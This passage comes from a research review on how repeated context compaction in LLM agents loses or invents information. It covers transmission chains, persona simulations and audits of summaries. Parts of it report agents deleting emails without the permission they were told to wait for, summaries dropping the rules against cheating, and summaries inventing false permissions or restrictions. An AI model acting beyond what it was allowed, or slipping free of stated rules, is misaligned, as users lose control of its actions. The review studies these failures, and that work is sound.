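An average like this can hide what happens in individual runs. Suppose instead that each summary has an 80% chance of copying the 0.15 exactly and otherwise omits it, and that the agent uses 0.50 from then on once the figure is omitted. The average after five passes is again about 0.39, but about a third of the runs still have 0.15 and the rest have 0.50. This pattern seems more realistic for a belief written as a figure, while gradual drift seems more likely for one expressed in words.

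### Chains of people

If the example is roughly right, texts that start out different should become more alike as they pass along a chain and end up close to whatever the people or models in the chain find typical. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) credits the chain design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who introduced it in 1932. In his method, called serial reproduction, each participant reproduces the previous participant's version. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) cites Bartlett's work among the studies showing that retelling simplifies content and makes it more uniform.

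*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses an idealised chain mathematically, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) restates the argument. Each learner sees data d from the previous learner and picks a hypothesis h with probability proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), where p(h) is the prior all the learners share. The learner then generates new data from h for the next learner. If the chain is long enough, each hypothesis turns up with probability p(h), regardless of the data that started the chain.

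This differs slightly from the shrinkage example, in which everyone approaches a single typical value. A Bayesian chain ends up distributed like the prior, which includes unusual hypotheses. Dana's simulation might therefore turn into a researcher drawn at random from the model's prior, rather than the average one, and that researcher could have strong opinions that Dana doesn't share. A test that looked only for blandness would miss this change.

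Kalish (2007) reported an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions from one another's answers, and the chains settled on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language evolution in which chains stop learning anything new after very few rounds. It also describes a form of training that prevents the prior from taking over, but this preserves only which group of hypotheses dominates, not the original weights. Similarly, a chain of summaries might keep the fact that Dana is sceptical but lose her 10% figure.

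The convergence result needs three strong assumptions: the learners share a prior, see only the data produced by the previous learner, and choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. A research agent violates the second whenever it reads a file or runs an experiment, because it then gets new evidence that corrects some of its beliefs. Such evidence could restore the simulated person's view on whether the effect carries over, but not her taste in research questions. The third assumption may also fail, because a model that always gives its most probable answer isn't sampling. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes stochastic from deterministic decision patterns in language models.

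People can also pass on a great deal. In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and then left a message for the next. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) takes this experiment as a model.

### Chains of language models

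Zhu and Griffiths tested the Bayesian prediction on GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In one task, the model was given the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. The experimenters then used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The chains started from probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but most ended close to 0 or 1, as similar chains of people do. So a model's typical answer can be at an extreme. If a model is biased towards treating training effects as either carrying over or not, repeated passes might push Dana's 0.15 down towards zero. A summary that states her figure would be safer than one that gives only a few examples, which is all GPT-4 had in each round.

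Perez and colleagues studied texts instead of estimates. They gave six language models 20 texts written by people. The task was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then repeated the task on the result, for 50 steps. The researchers ran each chain five times and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one. Applying the line repeatedly gives the same formula as the shrinkage example, in which the distance to an end point, or attractor, shrinks by a constant factor. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property.

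The strength of the attraction depended heavily on the instruction. It was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it without changing the meaning. Under rephrasing, the texts' original range of positivity survived fairly well, but toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. A compaction prompt resembles rephrasing more than continuing, which is mildly encouraging. But a simulated researcher does both in turn, since the agent continues from the summary for perhaps a hundred thousand tokens after each compaction. Perez and colleagues also found that some properties hardly changed after one step but changed dramatically over many, so testing Dana's simulation after its first compaction could be misleading.

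Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The texts lost factual accuracy slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai. One Thai chain began with a news item about a fine for a lorry driver whose slabs had wrecked a passing car. By the hundredth round, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

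Some of this loss was avoidable. When the temperature, which controls randomness, was close to zero, the English–French chains lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised. At the highest temperature, they kept getting worse. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the loss. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and translation, unlike compaction, isn't meant to shorten a text, so these loss rates are weak evidence of how much compaction would lose.

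Low randomness can even stop the changes. When Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times, always choosing the most likely next token, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", which mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran the most direct test of the shrinkage example. They wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash passed each text along a chain of 100 steps, with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Every chain was repeated 100 times. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended around 4.4, and the gap between the most and least assertive shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.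 The originally assertive texts still ended slightly higher, averaging 4.54 compared with 4.29 for the hedged ones.

That matches the predicted pattern, but the gap shrank more slowly. If every step had removed the same share of the gap, each would have kept about 98% of it, compared with 80% in Dana's example. The early steps probably removed more than 2%. In a companion study, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article with 26 marked details through transmission chains. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and about nine details remained at the end. The city's name survived in every run, but hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared after one step, and percentages within three. Most lost details disappeared without being replaced. For a credence written as a percentage, this looks more like the version of Dana's example in which a summary either copies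 the number or omits it.

Other results from the same experiments suggest which of a researcher's views repeated summaries would be most likely to drop. A text that attributed three positions on data privacy to different people kept fewer than one of them on average. When four arguments appeared in the same text, the two that people find more persuasive kept 25% of their content and the other two kept 14%, although all four survived about equally well in separate texts. An objection that most of Dana's field finds unconvincing might likewise lose more of its content, however good her reasons are.

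Yet after 100 steps, angry, anxious and joyful posts about a career change still expressed their original emotion in about 90% of runs or more, while disgust remained in only 4%. One final instruction then changed the audience by telling the model to pass the text on to a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, a larger drop than the 100 rewrites had caused.

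Prompts can also make chains look too reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially inflate how much they retain. It tests this by rerunning an earlier telephone game, with 15 agents in each chain, under three instructions: to relay the message as accurately as possible, to simply relay it, and to be inaccurate. In contrast, Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt asks for the important parts, which encourages the model to drop the rest, as compaction prompts also do.

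### When the agent is still working something out

In all these text chains, someone hands over a finished text, but a research agent has to summarise work it only partly understands. Liu tested that situation with ordinary agents. He built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules, which an agent explores by trial and error, earning up to five marks per life. Either a single agent plays eight lives and keeps its whole history, or eight agents play one life each and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives.

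The notes had enough room for all the rules of a world, because a designer could state them within the same limit. To find the cause, Liu varied what the note's writer could read and what the next agent received. The scores below are for gpt-6.1-sol in the second half of the sequence, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| What the next life starts with | What the writer of the note could read | Average marks out of 5 |
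|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | There is no note | 4.29 |
| The full history, with the same agent throughout | There is no note | 4.24 |

A fresh agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had been running throughout. Writing each note from the previous one caused 70% of the loss for this model, 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for a weaker model. The ten worlds exaggerate the effect, but it also appears across all 56. In that full set, gpt-6.1-sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 when the note writer could read every record, and 4.41 with its full history.

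The facts that the notes did contain were fairly durable. If a note stated a fact correctly, the next one did so 89% of the time. At that rate, about 56% of facts would survive five handoffs. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and what was still open, helped little. Stricter prompts did preserve more in the translation chains, but a translator has the whole text in view, and a better prompt can't help a writer report facts it has seen no evidence for.

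Liu argues that the loss occurs because a note can contain only what its writer has already understood. A rule that takes several lives to notice disappears because each writer sees only one life and the relevant observations seemed too unimportant to pass on. This suggests that Dana's explicit decisions, such as rejecting the grader, should last fairly well once they reach a summary, but her habits are more likely to be lost. If she looks for counterexamples eight times between two compactions, the summariser might notice, but a habit that appears only once in each interval will look like a one-off every time. An agent in one of these worlds can rediscover a missing rule when it loses a life, but nothing in Dana's project would penalise a simulation for no longer reasoning like her.

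Liu recommends keeping the raw record and writing every summary from it. Tirmazi and colleagues say deployed agents don't recompute summaries this way for every query because of the cost. By their estimate, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. But a simulated researcher would need a new summary only at each compaction. At the same prices, a 3,000-token summary of that history would cost a little over $8 and take less than a minute to write, plus the time to read the history. That is cheap for research that runs for weeks. The harder problem is that after a few compactions the full record no longer fits into the context window, so no single call can read all of it.

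## How well a summary of a person stands in for the full record

Liu's advice to write every summary from the raw record is easy to follow when the record fits into one context window. A long interview fits, and so do a person's answers to several hundred survey questions. Researchers have used both to build simulations of real people, and a few teams also built a second version from a summary and gave it the same questions. The real people answered those questions too, so we can measure how much accuracy is lost when the record is summarized once. These simulations resemble Dana more than coding agents or chains of rewritten texts do.

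### Two hours of talk as a list of facts

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and gave the same survey answers 79.5% of the time. This retest agreement is the usual benchmark, because a simulation can hardly predict people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do.

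To simulate someone, the researchers put material about that person into the prompt and told the model to answer as him or her. They first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced these results on 150 survey questions:

| Basis for the answers | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer to each question, without a model | 59.3% |
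| A short paragraph the person wrote about himself or herself | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The full interview plus answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A fair way to judge the summary is to ask how much of the full interview's lead over plain demographics it keeps:

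share of the lead kept = (summary − demographics) ÷ (full interview − demographics)

The full interview leads by 9.0 points and the summary by 8.3, so the summary keeps about 91% of the lead, a figure Park and colleagues calculate from unrounded data. A random fifth of the interview keeps 74%. Dividing one accuracy by the other would be misleading, because it would give 99% for the summary but also 87% for the demographic facts.

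The personality results are similar. The test measures five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and the researchers correlated each person's five simulated scores with the five real ones. The correlation was 0.83 with the full interview, 0.82 with the summary, 0.80 with a fifth of the interview and 0.73 with demographics. The difference between the interview and the summary could be due to chance. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the participants, was less accurate but showed the same pattern. It matched 64.0% of survey answers when given the interview and 63.4% when given the summary, and its accuracy hardly changed until the researchers removed more than 60% of the interview.

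The summaries were meant to show whether the simulations relied on what people had said or how they had said it. GPT-4o wrote them as lists of facts, such as a small home town, no siblings and two marriages, and left out most of the speaker's own wording. Accuracy fell only slightly without that wording, so the simulations seem to have relied mostly on the facts. This is encouraging for preserving Dana's stated opinions. We learn much less about her habits of reasoning, because a questionnaire records which option a person picked but not how she reached it.

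A list of facts can also stand in for much of the full record because one fact can support many answers. In Park and colleagues' example, the model can infer that someone who mentions being a student probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor at work. They estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For the other half, the model has to guess from what people are generally like, so a summary can't make those answers much worse. Dana's rejection of the second model as a grader is different because nothing else in her record implies it.

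A short description can also fail. Simulations built from paragraphs that people wrote about their own background and personality did no better than giving the sample's most common answers. The summariser could draw on two hours of answers, while the participants had to decide for themselves what to mention.

### Scores in place of answers

A summary did worse in a test reported in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected answers from 2,058 US adults to 500 questions, many of them from standard tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They used most of the answers to build "digital twins", or simulations of particular people, and then had the twins predict the answers to 88 questions they had held back. These came from classic experiments on biased judgement and from a study of whether people would buy 40 products at given prices.

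GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7% at predicting a person's answers when given the full text of their other answers, and 68.0% when given a summary. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and the people themselves scored 81.7% when they answered again. These scores include partial credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues. There is also no demographic baseline to measure from. The summary kept about 70% of the full text's lead over random guessing, but this overstates how well it did, because a model that knows nothing about a person usually beats random guessing.

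*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same participants and describes such a summary. It reduces about 128,000 characters to 13,000, or very roughly 30,000 tokens to 3,000, mostly by replacing answers with scores and percentiles. A person's 44 answers to the personality test, for example, become five trait scores and the person's rank on each. A percentile shows how the person differs from everybody else, which the raw answers don't, but it hides how the score came about. Someone who loves playing with ideas and has no interest in art can get the same middling score for openness as someone with the opposite tastes.

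A summary may reduce accuracy for reasons beyond the information it leaves out. When Toubia and colleagues added the summary to a full record in a structured format, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.9%, even though the record was still complete. The model may have relied on the summary at the expense of the details. But this was one of a dozen preliminary comparisons, and other format changes also moved the result by a point or two.

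Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 members of a German survey panel with three small open models, using either the person's raw answers (about 14,900 tokens) or a narrative summary (about 5,400 tokens). On average, simulations based on the raw answers were more accurate by 7.2 points for Ministral 3, 6.2 for Gemma 4 and 0.8 for Qwen 3, though the Qwen 3 difference could be chance. How much accuracy is lost by using a summary therefore depends heavily on the model using it.

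Kinzinger and Hartmann give an example of the detail lost in a summary. Asked whether she reacts with annoyance when others take attention away from her, one woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. In her summary, this became "does not react annoyed", which would also fit the second-lowest option. Dana's 10% could similarly become "doubts that the effect carries over". Yet the summaries barely affected how well the simulations reproduced the order of people's scores. A summarised Dana might therefore still be more sceptical than her colleagues, but no longer by the right amount.

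### Whether rich personal data help at all

In Peng and colleagues' test, the short summary did about as well as the full answers, but this is less encouraging because the full answers were not very useful either.

The mega-study by Peng and colleagues combined 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Twins given a person's full answers reached an accuracy of 0.748, again with partial credit. Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.746, and a model given no information about the person reached 0.734. Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. This is close to 1 if people with higher answers have twins with higher answers, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged about 0.20 with the full answers and 0.15 with demographics.

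The full answers thus improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example in which two demographically similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both people, while twins given the full answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the twins with the full answers show which person feels less in control.

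All this seems to conflict with the nine points that Park and colleagues gained from interviews. Some of the conflict comes from different measures. The personality correlation of 0.83 is calculated across the five traits within one person, and most people have somewhat similar profiles. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, for example, agreeableness averages 4.0 out of 5 and neuroticism 2.7, so a simulation can get much of the pattern right without any information about the individual. For the GPT-4o interview simulations, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 across the traits within a person, but only 0.48 across people.

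The newer model is probably not the reason. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy by about four points for every type of simulation, including the demographic one, so the simulations built from rich data kept almost the same lead. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.232.

A better explanation is how closely the personal data relate to the questions. The interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the General Social Survey, whereas the mega-study used personality scores and reasoning puzzles to predict reactions to entirely new topics. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the data probably contained little that any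 method could use to predict the answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann's results fit this explanation. They drew their test questions at random from the same pool as the personal data, and the full data raised one model's accuracy from about 65% to 76%.

Outsiders can't fully check how many of the survey answers were already in the interviews, because Park and colleagues have not released the interviews. The team did compare every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. Park and two of his co-authors have since founded a company that develops such simulations, which is one reason an independent replication would be useful.

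If relevance is what matters, Dana's old essays should help a simulation of her answer questions close to their subject, but help much less with a problem that first came up recently.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans, covering country, circumstances and personal values, and asked them to answer 15 questions about attitudes as that person. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.28 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the real person's answers, but 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile. The real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with that typical answer, so the simulations matched the profile more closely than the real people did.

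The models also tended to rely on whichever fact sounded most like the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, about two thirds of the profile's influence came from one item on following rules. Generating the answers again didn't recover the missing individual differences either. The variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained.

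Thirty-one facts contain far less information than a two-hour interview, so these results don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose demographic simulations also did badly. But a summary is also a short profile, so it could have the same effect. If it describes Dana as a sceptic, the simulation may doubt everything, though the real Dana presumably finds some results easy to believe.

### What an average can hide

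Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone matches 59.3% of individual answers. A simulation could therefore lose all information about the individual and still score only ten points below one with the full interview.

On a single question, high accuracy can hide the loss of individual differences. The General Social Survey asks whether people would approve of a police officer striking someone who had said vulgar and obscene things to him. Park and colleagues' GPT-4o simulations matched 94% of participants' answers, about as often as participants matched their own answers when asked again, but the correlation between simulated and real answers across people was −0.01. Nearly everyone gives the same answer, and the simulations gave it too, without identifying the exceptions. In the economic games, models that the researchers had fine-tuned on other participants'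 choices came closer to people's real choices than any of the prompted simulations, but also by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 participants with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers, but with the person they simulated on only 61%. Simulations based on both interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one on 64% and with the person on 73%. Running the same comparison on the summaries would be a better test of whether they preserve an individual than measuring their average accuracy.

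A more demanding test would also compare the simulation with other real people. This gives a discrimination measure:

discrimination = match with one's own person − average match with the other people

Suppose Dana and two colleagues answer ten yes-or-no questions about research. All three say yes to six of them. Dana alone says no to two others, and each colleague alone says no to one of the last two. Three simulations of Dana might then score as follows:

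| Simulation of Dana | Match with Dana | Average match with the colleagues | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything, the commonest answer each time | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Gets both of Dana's unusual answers right but misses two that all three share | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Copies Dana perfectly | 100% | 70% | +30 points |

The first two simulations are equally accurate, but the first resembles Dana's colleagues more than it resembles her. If we used that generic simulation for all three people, its discrimination scores would be −10 for Dana and +5 for each colleague, which average zero. The average is zero for any set of answers that is the same for everyone, however accurate.

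The second simulation makes two mistakes but gets the same discrimination score as the perfect copy, because the mistakes lower its match with everyone equally. A tester would therefore need to report both accuracy and discrimination. A fall in accuracy alone after a compaction would mean the simulation was making more mistakes but was still recognisably Dana, while a fall in discrimination alone would mean it was becoming more like other people.

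The other people in the comparison should be ones who could have done the same project, and the questions should be ones on which they disagree. Compared with a random sample of US adults, almost any simulated safety researcher would look distinctively like Dana. Dana's answers on a second occasion would provide the benchmark, as they do for accuracy.

### Describing a person and continuing her work

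These studies tested summaries under easier conditions than compaction creates. A model wrote each summary once, with the original record available, and only to describe a person, whereas an agent needs a compaction summary to continue its task. The summaries also left out less. Peng and colleagues' summary is about a tenth as long as the original, while the compaction in Anthropic's worked example kept only two or three per cent of the history. No simulation worked from its summary for weeks and then had that work summarised too.

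A survey is also an easy test of a simulation. It asks explicit questions and usually lists the possible answers, and Park and colleagues gave the model the person's material again with each batch of up to four questions. A researcher usually has to notice for herself that there is a decision to make, and each decision changes what she faces next. A simulation could give Dana's opinions correctly when asked but fail to act on them without a prompt.

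The economic games come a little closer to behaviour, and richer data didn't improve predictions of them. Participants decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics missed the real choice by 0.27 on average, those based on interviews by 0.28, and those based on both interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average every time would have missed by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. On average, the simulations' choices were closer to the most profitable option than people's were, and more personal information didn't correct that.

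Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they value, but not how these shape their behaviour when something is at stake. One remedy they propose is adding records of what people actually did. Dana's history includes a record of this kind, the forty or so occasions when she looked for counterexamples.

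## What working summaries keep and drop

Several teams have audited compaction summaries by listing items from the history and checking which ones the summary still contains. They studied coding agents and default assistants, not simulated individuals. But some of the items were instructions about how to work, which are the closest thing to Dana's habits that researchers have counted.

### What to build and how to work

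Salle and colleagues audited 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, each with at least one compaction. A model read the conversation before the compaction and extracted the constraints the user had stated that still applied, 269 in all. In a separate step, the model saw only the summary and decided whether an agent continuing from it would still know each constraint, even if the summary only paraphrased it.

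The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but losses varied widely by type. They dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements (six of 96), which specify what to build. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work (14 of 39), such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of exclusions, such as an order to leave a certain file alone. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few cases. With a stricter second judge from a different model family, the measured overall loss was 24.5%, but feature requirements still survived best.

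Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without the instruction to pause for review, though it will then continue in the wrong way. Losing a task requirement is fairly harmless when the agent has files, because it can often work out the requirement again from the code it has already written. The code doesn't show that the user wanted to review each phase. Instructions about how to work may also be dropped for a simpler reason. A summary that reports progress on a feature also records that somebody wanted the feature, but an agent can follow an instruction about how to work perfectly and still leave the summariser nothing to report about it.

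Benchmark scores barely reflect such losses. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, and saving the full history to a file didn't raise scores either. Good research from Dana's simulation after ten compactions is therefore weak evidence that it still works as she would.

One result suggests that some of the agent's reasoning is worth keeping. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning research, removing older reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43. It didn't lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex, and the test covered only three papers.

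### Three rules over thirty compactions

Salle and colleagues also tracked the same rules through many compactions. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Compaction removes that message, so the rules stay in the agent's context only if the summary includes them. The summary prompt contains an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

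On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary. If every later summary dropped the same share of the rules that were left, and each loss were independent of the others, the number missing after n compactions would be

3 × (1 − 0.693ⁿ)

because 0.92 is about 31% of three, which leaves 69.3%. The losses were in fact much slower:

| Compaction | Rules missing if the loss rate were constant | Rules missing in the summaries |
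|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 2.92 | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.99 | 2.41 |
| 30th | 3.00 | 2.65 |

At a constant rate, two rules would already be missing by the third compaction.

Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, and none omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 on average and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, with all three missing from 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries. If half of all runs lost 5% of their remaining rules at each compaction and the other half lost 57%, the average loss at the first compaction would be 31%. After ten compactions, the first half would have kept 60% of its rules and the second half almost none. About 2.1 rules would then be missing on average, compared with 2.9 if every run lost 31% each time. The later losses would come mainly from the first half, because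 the second half would have few rules left to lose.

The same can happen within a single run if some rules are easier to lose than others. A rule that has survived one summary is also in a form the next summariser can copy, like the facts that lasted in Liu's chains of notes. Because the judge assessed each summary separately, a rule missing from one summary could count as present in a later one, for instance if the agent had written it into a file.

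Losses within a single run probably build up more slowly than the table suggests, because the table pools models that compacted different numbers of times. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The figures for the tenth compaction and beyond therefore come mostly from the two GPT models, which omitted more than one rule per summary from the start. This change in the mix of models explains some of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93. For Dana's simulation, the choice of model could easily matter more than the number of compactions.

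Losses don't always slow down with repeated compaction. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project decisions in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and compacted it three times, with more work in between. The model retained 91% of the decisions after the first compaction, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. If each compaction had lost the same share as the first, 83% would have remained after the second and 75% after the third. Losses were probably greater because the later summaries had to be tighter, as total compression rose from 9-fold to 17-fold to 31-fold. Neither study gives a loss rate per compaction that would apply to another agent.

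All 20 decisions departed from what a model would assume by default. One was that the client had vetoed Redis, a popular data store, after an incident in production. This is the closest parallel in these audits to Dana's rejection of the second model as a grader, because in both cases someone ruled out the obvious choice for a reason specific to the project. The Redis veto was among the decisions lost by the third compaction. Zahn and Chana write that the model proceeds with the defaults without expressing uncertainty about the lost decisions, as the Bayesian argument would predict.

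### Isolated facts and side constraints

In another test, Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 invented drug facts 36.7-fold, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the rest. This suggests a direct question can reveal a gap that the agent would pass over while working.

The 40% figure is doubtful, though. With 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%. The summary had about 3,000 characters for 2,000 facts, or 1.5 per fact, so it couldn't have listed 800 of them unless they followed some pattern. When Zahn and Chana compared four models, none recalled more than 5% after 20-fold compression. A figure such as Dana's 10% would be at risk if the summariser treated it as one number among many, although her history isn't a list of 2,000 unrelated numbers.

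Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied side constraints, which are standing instructions about how an assistant works that aren't part of the task itself. They first staged a version of Summer Yue's accident, in which an agent had to review 460 emails and suggest deletions but wait for permission to act. Only five of 20 summaries kept the instruction to wait. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents did in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards, which makes Yue's diagnosis more plausible.

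For the main audit, the researchers wrote 15 constraints and inserted them one at a time at the start of long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens. On average, 17% survived. That average includes two methods that kept almost nothing and don't use a language model to write a summary. Without them, the average is about 23%, and individual results range from 0% to 98%.

The share of user constraints that survived depended heavily on both the prompt and the type of history. In research histories, where a single request leads to a long stretch of independent searching, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints with Pi's template, which has a heading for them, and 26% with a looser Anthropic prompt that has no such heading. In chats stitched together from many conversations, only 6.7% survived with Pi's template and 28.3% with Anthropic's prompt. Dana's fortnight is more like the research histories,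 so a heading for her opinions and methods might help a great deal, although nobody has tried one.

Of the kinds of constraint Wang and colleagues compared, summarising models generally did best with preferences, which decide between equally good options, such as citing primary sources over secondary ones. The models generally did worst with process constraints, such as always searching the web before answering. Dana's interest in failures over averages resembles a preference, while looking for counterexamples first is a process. However, each kind had only three examples, and the ranking varied between types of history.

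This is far below Claude Code's 81%, and the gap persists for constraints that occur naturally. When Wang and colleagues audited 126 constraints from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. One reason may be the standard for survival, since Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, whereas Wang and colleagues required it to appear as an instruction. The models also differed. Wang and colleagues used fairly small models on the software issues, and these typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 400 and 750. A frontier model writing several thousand tokens has room to keep more.

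### How long summaries get

A longer history doesn't get a proportionally longer summary. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarise material from question-answering and dialogue benchmarks. As the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens, and so fell from 48% of the input to 3%. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, summary length hardly changed between inputs of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

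Cim and colleagues suspect that models learn to write summaries of about a page because they see many examples of that length in training. They conclude that asking for more detail has little effect, but one model in their results was an exception. Its summaries grew from 0.79% of the input when the prompt asked for a concise summary to 4.16% when it asked for a very detailed one.

If the summary's length is roughly fixed, each event gets less space as the history between compactions grows. Dana's opinion of the grader would be easy to include after a day's work, but after a week the summary would also have to fit many more results and file names. Wang and colleagues found retention of up to about 90% in histories of 10,000 tokens, and much lower rates at 100,000. Compacting earlier might therefore preserve more at each step, but it would also require many more summaries, and neither team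 tested whether the gain would outweigh the effect of the extra rewriting.

Long histories also make summaries less predictable. Cim and colleagues had each model summarise the same text ten times. At 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20–34% of the mean, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens it was 43–172%, and the summaries shared less content. Two copies of Dana's simulation could therefore lose different information about her when they compact the same history, and an auditor who checked one summary might learn little about the next.

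### Claims that the history doesn't support

A summary can also add false information. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave agents invented office and coding tasks, each with a record of which actions were allowed, forbidden or in need of approval, and compared the permissions stated in the summaries with that record. For the two small open models in the main test, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction with no basis in the record, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. The real rates may be higher, because two AI readers had to agree on each case and they read only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged. Human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

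These rates are low for a single summary, but the risk adds up over a long run. If 2.4% of summaries contained an invented restriction and the errors were independent, a run with 30 compactions would have about a 52% chance of at least one such error.

Many of the inventions seem to have started as the agent's own guesses. In Chu's development tasks, 46 of 64 unsupported restrictions followed reasoning in which the agent had already linked the action to approval, often tentatively ("Before publishing, I might need approval"). The summary could turn that thought into a next step, such as requesting approval to publish. Woolford and Suzuki point out that a summary restates the agent's position in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. Dana's simulation might wonder aloud whether the effect depends on model size and, after a compaction, treat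 this as her view.

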